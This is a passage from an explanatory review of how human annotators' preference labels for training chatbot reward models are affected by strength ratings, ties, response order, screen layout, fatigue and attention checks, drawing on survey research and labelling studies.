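If the chosen response leads by 1 and the margin is 0, the loss is 0.31. Raising the margin to 1 increases the loss to 0.69, and the lead has to grow to 2 before the loss falls back to 0.31. Because Ana often uses "much better", her labels would therefore push the scores further towards her taste than Ben's would push them towards his. Wang and colleagues' weighting by strength of preference has the same drawback.

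Other developers use the strength of the preference to decide which pairs to keep. For Llama 3, Meta used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that Meta kept only the pairs in which annotators called one response "better" or "significantly better". Under this rule, the pair about the sky would stay in the training data with Ana's rating of "much better" but not with Ben's "slightly better".

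### Learning from the order of preferences

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that lets annotators mean different things by "much better". It groups comparisons, usually by annotator, and ranks those within each group from the strongest preference to the weakest. The reward model then learns to give stronger preferences larger reward gaps, without anyone having to set the size of each gap.

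Suppose Ben called one response much better in comparison 1 and slightly better in comparison 2. The method places comparison 1 first, comparison 2 second and a dummy entry with a fixed gap of 0 last. If the model's current gaps are 2 and 1, the probability of producing this order by picking one entry at a time is:

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2 + e^1 + e^0} \times \frac{e^1}{e^1 + e^0} \approx 0.67 \times 0.73 \approx 0.49$$

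If the gaps were swapped, the probability would be only 0.22. Training increases this probability, which pushes the gap for the stronger preference above the gap for the weaker one. The dummy entry pushes both gaps above 0, so the chosen responses score higher than the rejected ones. With only one comparison in a group, the formula is the same as the Bradley-Terry model.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared responses to 5,323 prompts. Four workers judged each pair, and each said whether their preference was clear or slight. The researchers tried three signals of strength and measured the reward models' accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of different prompts and responses:

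- Agreement among the four workers raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley-Terry training.
- Workers' stated strength raised it by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant.
- Response time did not help.

It makes sense that agreement works well, because the reward gap in a Bradley-Terry model already represents how consistently people choose one response over the other. But measuring agreement requires several people to judge each pair, and many projects collect only one label per pair. The reward model trained with agreement matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs, though this saves less if each pair needs four workers instead of one.

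Stated strength may have done poorly partly because workers had only two levels. Within a group, the method can learn only from comparisons with different levels, and one level was more common than the other. The researchers also blame noise in people's reports of their own preferences. The labels still contained some information, since they worked better than random rankings. In the small memory study, people also seemed to repeat "much better" choices more often than "slightly better" ones.

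Response time seemed promising because people usually choose faster when their preference is strong. In simulations with artificial response times, ResponseRank matched ordinary training using 61% to 83% of the data. In MultiPref, workers also judged the responses on several qualities and explained their choices, so the recorded time included much more than the comparison. The MultiPref result therefore doesn't rule out that response times from a simpler task could be useful.

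### Is "don't know" an honest answer?

Survey researchers have argued for years about "don't know" options. Some think these options encourage satisficing, because people can click "don't know" instead of working out what they think. Others consider having no opinion a valid answer and say that forcing people to choose lowers the quality of the data. Converse's theory of non-attitudes supports the second view. He thought people invent opinions partly because they assume the interviewer expects them to have one.

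If offering a "don't know" option removes mostly random answers, the remaining answers should be more reliable. Alwin and Krosnick did not find this in their 96 questions, although the 1984 study did. One difficulty is that people also choose "don't know" for reasons other than having no opinion. Some don't want to think about the question or reveal their view, and some know roughly where they stand but not which point on the scale fits.

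There is little sign so far that annotators abuse a "don't know" option. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment by Beck and others (2022) that offered it to half of the annotators. Fewer than 3% chose it, and the overall distribution of labels did not change. In another study, annotators marking relationships between things in a text could flag their answers as uncertain. They used the flag more often for some kinds of text, and the trained model also struggled with those texts, so the flags seem to have identified difficult material, not just lazy annotators.

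The 3% figure doesn't prove that the other labellers knew the answer. Some may have guessed, or worried that admitting ignorance would make them look bad. Neither study tested preferences between chatbot responses, where an annotator may understand both texts and still prefer neither.

Comparison tasks should offer "don't know" and "equally good" as separate options because developers need to treat them differently. A tie indicates that the two answers should get similar scores. If an annotator can't judge two answers about contract law, their response tells the developer nothing about the scores, so the developer should leave it out or find someone who can judge them. Annotators who are given only one of these options may use it for both purposes, as some participants in Ou and colleagues' study apparently did with "I don't know".

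### A Bradley-Terry model with ties

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper extended the Bradley-Terry model to ties in 1967. They assumed that a person gets a noisy impression of the difference between two items and declares a tie when it is too small to notice. In their model, the probabilities that A wins and that the two responses tie are:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \nu e^{r_B}}$$

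$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{(\nu^2 - 1)\, e^{r_A} e^{r_B}}{(e^{r_A} + \nu e^{r_B})(e^{r_B} + \nu e^{r_A})}$$

The tie parameter, ν, is at least 1, and larger values make ties more common. When ν is 1, ties never happen and the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley-Terry model. If ν is 2 and responses A and B have equal scores, each wins with probability 1/(1 + 2), or one third, and they tie with the same probability. If A's score is higher by 1, A wins 58% of the time, B wins 16% and they tie 27%.

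The model assumes that all annotators are equally ready to declare a tie. Ana and Ben may differ on this, as they do on "much better", so a project with enough labels per person could estimate a separate ν for each annotator.

### What happens when ties disappear

A developer who doesn't want ties can either make annotators choose a winner or discard the tied pairs. Both can distort the reward gap. The table shows what happens under the Rao-Kupper model when A really leads by 1, ν is 2, and the developer fits an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the remaining choices:

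| Treatment of ties | Share of choices for A | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators must choose, and toss a mental coin | 71% | 0.90 |
| Annotators must choose, and follow their faint impression | 73% | 1.00 |
| The developer discards the ties | 79% | 1.31 |

The first row follows from a result in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024). Liu and colleagues assume that people who see no difference choose at random, which makes A's lead look smaller than it is. The effect grows as people become more likely to see ties. If ν is 3, equal responses tie half the time, and forced choices make small gaps look about a quarter smaller. Liu and colleagues propose correcting for this during training, with an adjustment that works much like Meta's margin.

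Their assumption may be too pessimistic. If annotators can still sense which response is slightly better, a forced choice recovers the correct gap, as the second row shows. Wang and colleagues' annotators often consistently preferred one of two responses with the same helpfulness rating, which is some evidence that they can. But Meta's reward model predicted the choices that annotators called "negligibly better/unsure" little better than chance, which suggests that many of these choices were close to random. Malhotra and Krosnick advise against asking some survey respondents which way they lean.

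Forbidding ties is most harmful when annotators settle near-ties by a shared habit, such as picking the longer response, because these choices don't cancel out over many labels.

Discarding ties exaggerates the gap in the third row because it removes many of the cases in which A's lead was hard to see. This effect depends on how ties arise. In Roger Davidson's 1970 model, which treats ties differently, discarding them leaves the gap unchanged. Either way, discarding ties wastes labels the developer has paid for, and about 31% of the comparisons in Bansal and colleagues' experiment were ties. A single tie is also evidence that two responses deserve similar scores, which the reward model could otherwise learn only from many split votes.

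### Training on ties

In 2024, several groups tested whether models benefit from training on ties. Chen and colleagues had a model translate each sentence 32 times and scored the translations automatically. They paired the best translation with the worst as a clear preference and treated the two with the closest scores as a tie. Ordinary DPO, which must treat one response in every pair as the winner, produced worse translations when they added the ties to the training data. Versions of DPO based on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models did about as well with ties as ordinary DPO did without them, and they stayed closer to the original language model.

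Training only on clear pairs also made the model overconfident. For most tied translations, it gave one an almost certain chance of winning. In the setting that gave the best results, a model trained this way recognised only 33% of new ties, compared with 72% for the Rao-Kupper version trained on both kinds of pair. An automatic score determined these ties, and Liu and colleagues used language models to label theirs, so neither study shows what happens when people decide what counts as a tie.

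Guo, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *TODO*, did include human-labelled ties in one of their tests, using votes from the public comparison site now called Arena. They trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, with ordinary DPO and with their own version based on the Rao-Kupper model, and measured how often each predicted preferences correctly:

| Training method | No ties | 17% ties |
|---|---|---|
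| Ordinary DPO | 77.5% | 76.3% |
| DPO with a tie model | 76.8% | 78.5% |

Including ties helped when the training method could represent them and hurt slightly when it could not. This supports keeping ties, but the best result with ties was only one percentage point above the best result without them, which could be chance. The test also did not compare allowing ties with forcing a choice, which would require showing the same pairs to two groups of annotators and giving only one group a tie option.

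Some newer methods still ignore ties. Kaufmann and colleagues discarded ties when they trained ResponseRank, although they suggest using them as a sign of a small difference. In their rankings, a tie could be placed just above the dummy entry and below even the slightest preference.

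## Do order and layout change the labels?

The labels can change depending on which response is shown first, the order in which each annotator sees the items, and how many questions are on a screen. Randomising which response comes first solves most of the problem with response order. The order of the items is harder to deal with, because annotators carry impressions from one item to the next.

### Why lists favour the first or last option

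In 1984, the General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults, showed people a card listing 13 qualities of a child and asked them to choose the three most desirable. About two-thirds saw the list in its standard order and the rest saw it reversed. *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1987) found that people favoured the qualities near the top. Good manners was among the three choices of 26% of people when it came first and 10% when it came last. Honesty fell from 66% to 48% when it moved from third place to eleventh. People chose good judgement, which stayed near the middle, about equally often on both cards.

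Krosnick and Alwin argue that order matters because people give some options more thought than others. People reading a list think hardest about the first few options, then have less attention left for the later ones, which they compare with the first. They also tend to look for reasons to choose an option rather than reasons to reject it, so more thought usually means more support. Someone who is satisficing may stop at the first acceptable option. In line with this, the order of options on the card had more influence on people with less education and smaller vocabularies.

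The same theory predicts the opposite result when an interviewer reads the options aloud. Each new option interrupts people's thoughts about the previous one, so people have the most time to think about the last one, which is also the freshest in memory. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, tested this with 548 experiments on two-option questions in Gallup telephone polls. On average, an option gained 2.2 percentage points when people heard it last instead of first. The gain was larger when the options were whole sentences, and when they were not simple opposites, as with "trustworthy" and "dangerous". Chatbot responses are much longer than a sentence, and both responses in a pair can be good, so order might matter more for responses read aloud than for most poll questions.

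### Showing responses one after the other

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) tested order effects in people's judgments of chatbot responses. The researchers took 100 prompts from PRISM, with two responses to each, and made a spoken version of every response. After they excluded people who failed an attention check, 94 raters in the United States remained; 48 read the responses and 46 listened to them. Each rater judged 20 pairs. The two responses in a pair came one after the other, and the researchers balanced which came first. Raters scored each response on PRISM's 100-point slider, then chose a winner or declared a tie.

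Raters scored the second response about 2.6 points higher than the first, with a margin of error of about 2 points. The effect was about the same for readers and listeners, so reading did not produce the preference for early options that Krosnick and Alwin found with printed lists. Raters may have favored the second response because people asked to compare two texts wait until they have seen both before deciding, and by then the second is fresher in memory.

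A shift of 2.6 points is small compared with the gap between the two ratings when people named a winner, which averaged 42 points for readers and 28 for listeners. When people declared a tie, the gap was only three or four points. The order will therefore rarely reverse a clear choice, but it could decide a close one.

Follow-up experiments used other voices and spoken versions of the earlier conversation. Four of the five new groups again rated the second response higher, by 1.2 to 3.3 points, while the fifth rated the first response 1.6 points higher. Each group had only 15 to 23 people, so any one difference is weak evidence on its own.

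Both readers and listeners in the main experiment rated longer responses higher, but the increase was about 40% larger for readers. This difference only just reached statistical significance. The longer responses may have been better, but both groups judged the same words, so quality alone does not explain why length mattered more to readers. Readers can see how long a response is and skim it, whereas listeners have to listen to all of it.

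Average ratings stayed stable over the 20 pairs, even though raters got faster. Broukhim and colleagues interpret the faster pace as a result of practice, not declining effort. The stable average is only weak evidence for that, because raters who stopped reading and kept clicking near the same point on the slider would also have stable averages.

### How many raters does a response need?

Broukhim and colleagues also measured how much one person's rating reveals about a response. They used the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from consistent differences between responses and not from differences between raters or random error. It was 0.24 for a single reader and 0.31 for a single listener, which is poor by the usual standards. Averaging the ratings of k people raises it:

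$$\text{reliability of } k \text{ raters} = \frac{k \times r}{1 + (k - 1) \times r}$$

Here r is the reliability of one rater. For text, the formula gives a reliability of 0.49 with three raters and 0.56 with four. With the study's average of about nine raters per response, reliability was 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text. Text would need about ten raters to reach 0.75, the usual threshold for "good" reliability.

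These figures may understate the reliability of comparisons, because they also count differences in how people use the scale as unreliability. The study's figures for agreement on winners don't show whether this is the case. One was close to zero, but the calculation recorded choices by position, so two people who saw the responses in opposite orders and chose the same one counted as disagreeing.

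Readers and listeners often seemed to prefer different responses. Their average ratings favoured the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, and about 50 would match by chance. Some of this disagreement must come from noise in the averages, especially for close pairs, and the researchers did not compare two separate panels of readers to show how much. But in a statistical test, hearing the responses instead of reading them did shift preferences on some prompts, in different directions.

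### Do position effects remain when responses are side by side?

Most labelling screens show both responses together, and Broukhim and colleagues note that this is often meant to reduce order effects. It may well help, because annotators can go back and forth between the responses, but they still have to read one first. The readers in the experiment favoured the second response even though they could reread the first.

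*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) offers a little more evidence. Crowdworkers compared pairs of model outputs in both orders, and the researchers counted how often the same position won both times. Someone choosing at random would pick the first position twice for about 25% of pairs and the last position twice for another 25%. The crowdworkers picked the position they favoured more twice for 20% of pairs.

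This result is less reassuring than it looks. Someone with clear preferences and no position bias would score close to 0, and the researchers reported only the higher of the two figures. If the other was also about 20%, the workers were inconsistent but not biased. If it was 5%, they leaned heavily towards one position. (AI judges do lean, and those in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the first response in every language tested.)

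It is still unclear how much human annotators favour one side of the screen. Developers can check this in their own data if the software places responses at random and records where each one appeared. If annotators have no side preference, they should choose each side about half the time.

### What randomising the positions does

The Bradley-Terry model can include a position effect. Let b be the advantage, in units of reward, that a response gets from appearing in the position annotators favour. When A is in that position, the probability that A wins is:

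$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B + b)}}$$

When B is in the favoured position, b is subtracted instead of added. Suppose A's reward is 1 higher than B's and b is 0.5. A wins 81.8% of the time in the favoured position and 62.2% in the other. If annotators see each order half the time, A wins 72.0% of comparisons, against 73.1% with no position effect. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices would give a reward gap of 0.94 instead of 1.

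The table shows how the result changes with the size of the position effect when A always leads by 1:

| Position effect (b) | A wins in favoured position | A wins in other position | Average | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 81.8% | 62.2% | 72.0% | 0.94 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 0.80 |
| 2 | 95.3% | 26.9% | 61.1% | 0.45 |

The better response stays ahead in every row because each response appears in the favored position equally often. But a strong position effect shrinks its lead considerably, and annotators who always clicked the same side would reduce it to zero.

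A position effect of 0.5 would be large, because the response in the favored position would beat an equally good one 62% of the time. The average shift in the telephone experiments corresponds to a b of only about 0.04 for evenly matched options. With a b that small and both orders equally common, A would still win 73.1% of the time.

Keeping the same order throughout is riskier. When b is 0.5, a new model's responses with a true lead of 1 appear to lead by 1.5 if they are always in the favoured position. If they are always in the other position and their true lead is 0.3, they win 45% of the time, and the reward model learns to score them lower than the responses they are compared with.

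Randomising the order does not correct individual labels. Krosnick and Alwin pointed out that in surveys it turns the order effect into unreliability, and each person's answer is still distorted. Nobody can adjust a single binary choice for order afterwards, which is partly why Broukhim and colleagues recommend collecting ratings for audio. But with thousands of choices and a record of the order, a developer can estimate b along with the scores and recover the correct gap, provided b is similar for all annotators and pairs.

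### One screen or two?

The layout of the questions can affect labels as well. The clearest evidence is the hate speech experiment that Eckman and colleagues cite. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, recruited 917 people to label 3,000 tweets and randomly assigned them to five versions of the task. Three people labelled each tweet in each version:

| Version of the task | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
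|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The low figures for the single screen are consistent with survey research. Eckman and colleagues review eye-tracking studies which found that people don't read every option when a question asks them to select all that apply. In the last two versions, annotators applied each label less often when it came in the second half of the job.

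To see whether layout affects trained models, Kern and colleagues trained a separate BERT model, a small language model often used for classification, on the labels from each version. They tested each model on labels from all five versions and measured balanced accuracy, which here is the average of the accuracy on tweets with the label and the accuracy on tweets without it. For offensive language, the model trained on one-screen labels scored 77.2%, and the others scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. That model also scored lowest when the test labels came from the one-screen version, so a mismatch between training and test layouts does not explain its lower score.

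For hate speech, the one-screen model scored 69.0%, compared with 70.4% for the two-screen version that asked about hate speech first and 68.1% for the one that asked about offensive language first. Splitting the questions therefore doesn't always produce a better model. Higher accuracy also shows only that a model could predict the labels more easily from the text, not that the labels are more valid, because the tweets had no known right answers.

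Layout affected what the models learned. For offensive language, the one-screen model's predictions agreed with those of the other four models at 0.68 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement. The other four models' predictions agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90.

An earlier study, *Improving Labeling Through Social Science Insights* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2022), found that follow-up questions can cause further problems. Its 1,007 annotators each labelled 20 tweets. Some were asked first whether a tweet was hate speech, and then about offensive language only if they said no. Others were asked first about offensive language, and then about hate speech only if they said yes. According to Kern and colleagues, annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech in the first version, 39.3% in the second, and 41.3% when they chose from a list on a single screen.

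In both versions with a follow-up question, annotators more often gave the answer that avoided it. About 27% of tweets got neither label when "not offensive" ended the task, compared with about 19% on the single screen. Survey respondents sometimes learn to give answers that spare them extra questions, and annotators may have done the same. But the order of the questions could also have changed how they understood the two terms.

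The annotators were classifying tweets, so the findings apply most directly to feedback screens that add yes-or-no questions, as InstructGPT's did. They don't show that splitting a screen would change which of two responses an annotator prefers.

### How earlier items affect later ones

An item that an annotator has just judged can influence the next judgement in two ways. In a contrast effect, the next item seems less like the previous one than it really is, just as people look shorter beside someone very tall. In an assimilation effect, it seems more like the previous one, as one unethical politician can make others seem less ethical. After a series of garbled explanations, an annotator might be impressed by a mediocre one, or might lose confidence in the model and read the next response more sceptically.

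Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017) analysed three crowdsourced datasets in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* and found that labels depended partly on the preceding item. The direction of the effect can vary, so a developer can't assume that a poor item will make the next one look better.

Beck and colleagues found signs of a contrast effect in their hate speech study. Annotators labelled moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after seeing milder tweets, but only 33% of the time after seeing worse ones. These results come from a set of only 20 tweets, and the slide presentation that reports them, *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights* (Eckman, Beck and colleagues, 2022), describes them as preliminary.

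In a second study, published in 2024, the same research group found that annotators became less likely to label tweets as hateful or offensive as the task went on. In his doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) describes this effect as small. Annotators may have become tired or bored, or earlier tweets may have made later ones seem milder. The study's design could not separate these explanations.

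This kind of shift should affect comparisons less than ratings or classifications, because a change in the annotator's standard applies to both responses. But earlier items can still affect the choice by changing what the annotator pays attention to. For example, someone who has spent an hour correcting factual errors might focus more on accuracy. None of these studies tested preferences between chatbot responses, so it is not known how often this happens.

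### Does shuffling the items help?

Eckman and colleagues suggest showing items in random order. If a borderline tweet is labelled hate speech 51% of the time after milder tweets and 33% of the time after worse ones, and both contexts are equally common, about 42% of its labels will be hate speech. This is fairer than always showing it after the worst tweets, but the context still influences every label. With only one annotator per tweet, two equally hateful tweets could get different labels because of what came before them.

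Each annotator needs a separately shuffled list. If everyone sees the same random order, the same tweet always comes just before a borderline one, and adding annotators won't average out the first tweet's influence on the second one's label.

Shuffling can't change what is in a batch, either. If most of the tweets are extremely hateful, a borderline tweet will usually follow an extremely hateful one in any order. Something similar could happen when annotators rate chatbot responses while the model is improving. As they get used to better responses, they might give a 4 to a response they would have given a 5 a few weeks earlier. Comparing responses from the same week would avoid most of this problem.

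Random order also conflicts with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the items whose labels should teach the model the most. These are often the items that are hardest for the model to classify. An annotator might therefore see many borderline tweets in a row and shift their standard in response. The resulting labels influence which tweets the algorithm selects next, so one annotator's shift could affect what later annotators see.

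In 2024, Eckman and colleagues knew of no research that had considered both what the model needs to learn and how order affects annotators. Survey researchers have a similar way of choosing questions, but few use it, partly because they worry about order effects. A labelling project could let the algorithm choose a batch and then shuffle it separately for each annotator. The algorithm would then no longer control the order within the batch, but annotators would still judge each tweet against unusually many borderline cases.

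## Do annotators tire and take shortcuts?

Annotators may also answer differently as they get tired or bored during a long job. Survey respondents take more shortcuts late in a questionnaire, though the effect is often small. The evidence on labelling is mixed. Annotators nearly always speed up, and in several studies their work got no worse. But few of these studies involved comparing chatbot responses, and the usual checks would miss some of the most likely shortcuts.

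### Late answers in long questionnaires

Galesic and Bosnjak (2009), in *Effects of Questionnaire Length on Participation and Indicators of Response Quality*, told people that an online questionnaire would take 10, 20 or 30 minutes. They shuffled the blocks of questions so that the later ones were not simply easier or duller. People answered later questions faster, wrote shorter answers to open-ended questions, and varied their answers less on questions arranged in a grid.

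Making a long survey 15 minutes longer may not make the answers much worse. In *Surely Shorter is Better?*, Hanson, Aizpurua and colleagues (2025) gave some Austrians a 50-minute version of the European Social Survey and others a 35-minute version. The shorter version did not clearly improve answer quality. But both versions were long, so people may have tired before the shorter one ended.

Straightlining, the extreme form of uniform answering, means choosing the same option for every question. According to Eckman and colleagues, it is most common in grids of questions with identical response options. A comparison job resembles a very long grid because it repeats one question.

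Other shortcuts don't show up in the answers, but eye-tracking can reveal them. *Eye-Tracking Data* (Galesic, Tourangeau and colleagues, 2008) found that respondents were reluctant to look at options that were initially hidden, and that some people took such shortcuts more than others. In *Lost in the crowd?*, 32 people chose between a conventional and a complementary medical treatment while a camera tracked their eyes. When the screen listed three attributes of the treatments, between 88% and 100% of participants looked at all of them. With eight attributes, only about half did. This measure is generous, because it counted an attribute as viewed even if the participant looked at it for only one of the treatments.

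The closest survey equivalent to preference labelling is the conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two options, such as political candidates, each described by a list of attributes. *The Number of Choice Tasks and Survey Satisficing in Conjoint Experiments* reports that people completed as many as 30 choices with only limited increases in satisficing. This is encouraging, but an annotator might make 30 comparisons in an hour or two and then continue for the rest of the day.

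### Shortcuts in a comparison task

An annotator who is tired of reading explanations of why the sky is blue could save effort in several ways. Most of them would leave some pattern in the labels, but careful work can produce similar patterns:

| Shortcut | Pattern in the data | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking the same side every time | Long runs of one side | Luck, if the runs are short |
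| Choosing the longer response | Longer responses win more often | Longer responses may be better |
| Choosing the response with headings or bullets | Formatted responses win more often | Formatting can make a response clearer |
| Going by first impressions | Very short response times | One response may be obviously better |
| Reading only the openings | Errors near the end don't affect the choice | The annotator may not recognise the errors |

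The easiest shortcut to spot is choosing the same side many times in a row, provided the software places responses at random. An annotator who judges 500 pairs carefully still has about a 38% chance of choosing the same side ten times in a row at least once. The chance of a run of 20 is only about one in 2,000, so a developer who finds one should look at that annotator's other work.

An annotator who always picks the longer response is much harder to catch, because their choices switch sides as often as anyone's and the shortcut raises agreement figures. Even if longer responses tend to win, that doesn't prove anyone is taking the shortcut. To find out, the developer needs pairs in which the longer response is clearly worse. Wu likewise concluded that the metrics developers currently monitor do not reveal the problems in the swapped-choice experiment.

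### Three annotators and 3,565 tweets

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of quality declining during a labelling job. Three students, all native speakers of Setswana, labelled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in that language. After a training round, they worked through seven batches of 500. Their chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last.

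The researchers also looked for "autopilot" labelling by measuring runs of identical labels in a row. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training round to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches. The increase was steady for two students and weaker for the third. Runs of five or more became more common in the batches where agreement was lowest.

This is weaker evidence of autopilot than it seems, because the researchers did not calculate how long the runs would be by chance. In the final dataset, about 43% of tweets were neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive. If tweets with these labels came in random order, a perfectly attentive annotator would produce runs averaging about 1.6 tweets, which is between the early and late figures. In a batch with 55% neutral, 35% negative and 10% positive tweets, the average would be nearly 1.8. Some of the growth in run length could therefore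 come from changes in the mix of tweets.

The fall in agreement is harder to dismiss, but tiredness is only one possible cause. The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people working at the same time share similar energy levels and interpret borderline tweets similarly. The students could not see each other's labels, but if they were sitting together they may also have discussed difficult tweets. The time gaps also grew in later batches, as coursework deadlines and the end of term approached, so the effect of the gaps is hard to separate from that of fatigue.

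With only three annotators, the habits of one or two people can determine the result. The students also never relabelled early tweets at the end, which would have shown whether their standards had changed.

### Faster without getting worse

Larger studies are more encouraging. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analysed about nine million labels from Mechanical Turk workers who described images, wrote questions about them, or checked other workers' questions and answers. Quality hardly changed over weeks and months of repetition, though they had expected it to fall. Among workers who completed at least 100 tasks, the checkers agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at the start and 89.0% at the end, while their time per item fell from 4.5 seconds to less than 3.4. The accuracy of image descriptions fell only from 97.9% to 96.6%, although the busiest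 1% of describers worked the equivalent of 45 eight-hour days.

Hata and colleagues estimated that about 7% of the people describing images and 2% of those writing questions took a shortcut that these figures don't reflect. These workers increasingly wrote generic phrases that would fit almost any image, so their descriptions were accurate but not very informative.

The workers judged simple facts, such as whether a zebra has stripes, and could stop whenever they liked. The study also followed each person from their first task to their last, so averaging would largely hide a drop in performance every afternoon.

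In *How Annotation Trains Annotators*, Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues (2026) studied a more subjective task. Their 25 annotators, who included psychologists, teachers and teenagers, identified techniques of social influence in dialogues. Each labelled 30 dialogues, then about 175 others over two weeks, then the original 30 again from scratch. The average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes. Agreement between annotators hardly changed, from 0.32 to 0.33, and their written answers gained detail more often than they lost it. The experts listed an average of 3.3 possible consequences of the influence, up from 2.3, while the non-experts listed about as many as before.

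Declining effort alone therefore does not explain the faster work. But the annotators had read these 30 dialogues once before, and a question-and-answer session after the first round may also have helped.

In preference labelling itself, Broukhim and colleagues' raters also sped up without their average ratings drifting, but over only 20 pairs.

### Practice or carelessness?

Annotators can speed up because they are learning the task or because they are gradually ceasing to read, but researchers often interpret rising speed as learning. In *Error Span Annotation* (2024), for example, raters of machine translations became about 0.2 seconds faster with each passage, which the paper calls a learning effect. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) provides better evidence of learning, because the quality of labels on summaries rose as annotators gained experience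 and got faster. Even there, much of the time saved came from no longer requiring annotators to type out their reasons.

Annotators may speed up through practice or carelessness, and developers can help distinguish the two by comparing the time spent on long and short responses. Practised annotators work faster because they know the guidelines and the buttons, but they still have to read, so they should still spend longer on long responses. Careless annotators skip the reading and may take 15 seconds whatever the length. Developers can also repeat some early pairs at the end of the job, as Markiewicz and colleagues did with dialogues, preferably with the sides swapped. They can also include responses with a serious error in either the first or the last paragraph. If annotators still catch errors in the first paragraph but start missing those in the last, they have probably stopped reading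 to the end.

Speed alone did not predict disagreement in the tweet study. The students' median time per label fell from about 20 seconds to under 9, but they were no faster on the tweets they disagreed about than on the ones they agreed about. They sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still stable. Agreement dropped most sharply later, after their speed had levelled off.

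*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell whether a fast annotator is taking shortcuts. Seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories, making six judgements per pair. One student took a median of 108 seconds per pair. Each story was about 500 words long, so this meant reading more than 550 words a minute, even if the judgements took no time. The researchers kept this student's answers because the student was a trained, professional reader who worked at a steady pace, and because removing the answers changed the preference figures by at most 1.9 percentage points.

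The check on influence can detect an annotator who pulls the average in an unusual direction, but not one who adds noise. The students chose stories from the "reasoning" models 55.2% of the time. If one of the seven had tossed a coin for every pair, removing that person would have changed this figure by only about 0.9 percentage points. Three of the seven students reported fatigue, and one of those said it would have changed their answers.

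A quick choice can reflect a strong preference as well as carelessness, so response times are most useful for finding answers given too quickly for the annotator to have read the text. The average example in Meta's Llama 2 data was roughly 600 words long, so someone who answered in ten seconds could not have read it. A long response time is weak evidence of careful reading, because the annotator may have been doing something else.

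### What attention checks catch

The simplest attention check is an instruction such as "Choose yellow below". In surveys, it helps identify people who are rushing or not reading the questions. As of 2024, Eckman and colleagues had not seen such checks in labelling tasks. An annotator who reads every instruction but only skims the two responses would still pass this check.

Labelling projects more often use known-answer items, which look like ordinary items but have an answer the developer has already decided. Hata and colleagues hid three in every set of 58 yes-or-no questions. They wrote more than 11,000 of these items so that workers could not memorise the answers, and scored each worker on the most recent 30. Some workers had to score 96%, which allowed one mistake in 30, and others had to score 70%, which allowed eight.

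A lenient threshold like this reliably catches only the worst work. Someone who guesses every answer has less than a 1% chance of making eight or fewer mistakes in 30, but someone who reads half of the items and guesses the rest has about a 67% chance. The strict threshold would catch nearly all of these people, but also many good workers. In a pilot, the median worker was 95.5% accurate, and a person with that accuracy would make more than one mistake about 39% of the time.

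The strict threshold also didn't make people more careful. Workers averaged between 93% and 95% accuracy regardless of their threshold or whether they could see their score. Of the 267 workers who could see their score and needed 96%, 200 stopped working once they fell below that threshold. Known-answer items therefore seem to select good annotators rather than improve them. Selection can work quickly. In the question-writing data, a worker's average accuracy on the first five tasks predicted their accuracy at the end with an average error of 3.4 points.

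People can reasonably disagree about most pairs of responses, so few pairs have known answers that developers can use to check annotators' work. Developers have to use pairs in which one response is obviously bad, and bad responses are often short or garbled. If the better response is longer in 80% of these pairs, an annotator who always chooses the longer one will pass 80% of the checks without reading either response. Developers can catch this shortcut by including pairs that set a padded, wrong answer against a short, correct one, but only if they anticipate it.

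Projects often combine several checks and report only the total number of exclusions. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded 151 of its 972 judgements (16%) for incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. The total doesn't show how many were discarded for inattention.

Software can also ask people who click too quickly to slow down. Eckman and colleagues propose trying this with annotators, citing a 2017 study by Conrad and others in which such prompts slowed survey respondents without making them quit. The prompts may work best on people who are rushing without realizing it, since someone determined to skip the reading can wait before clicking.

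### A full day of comparisons

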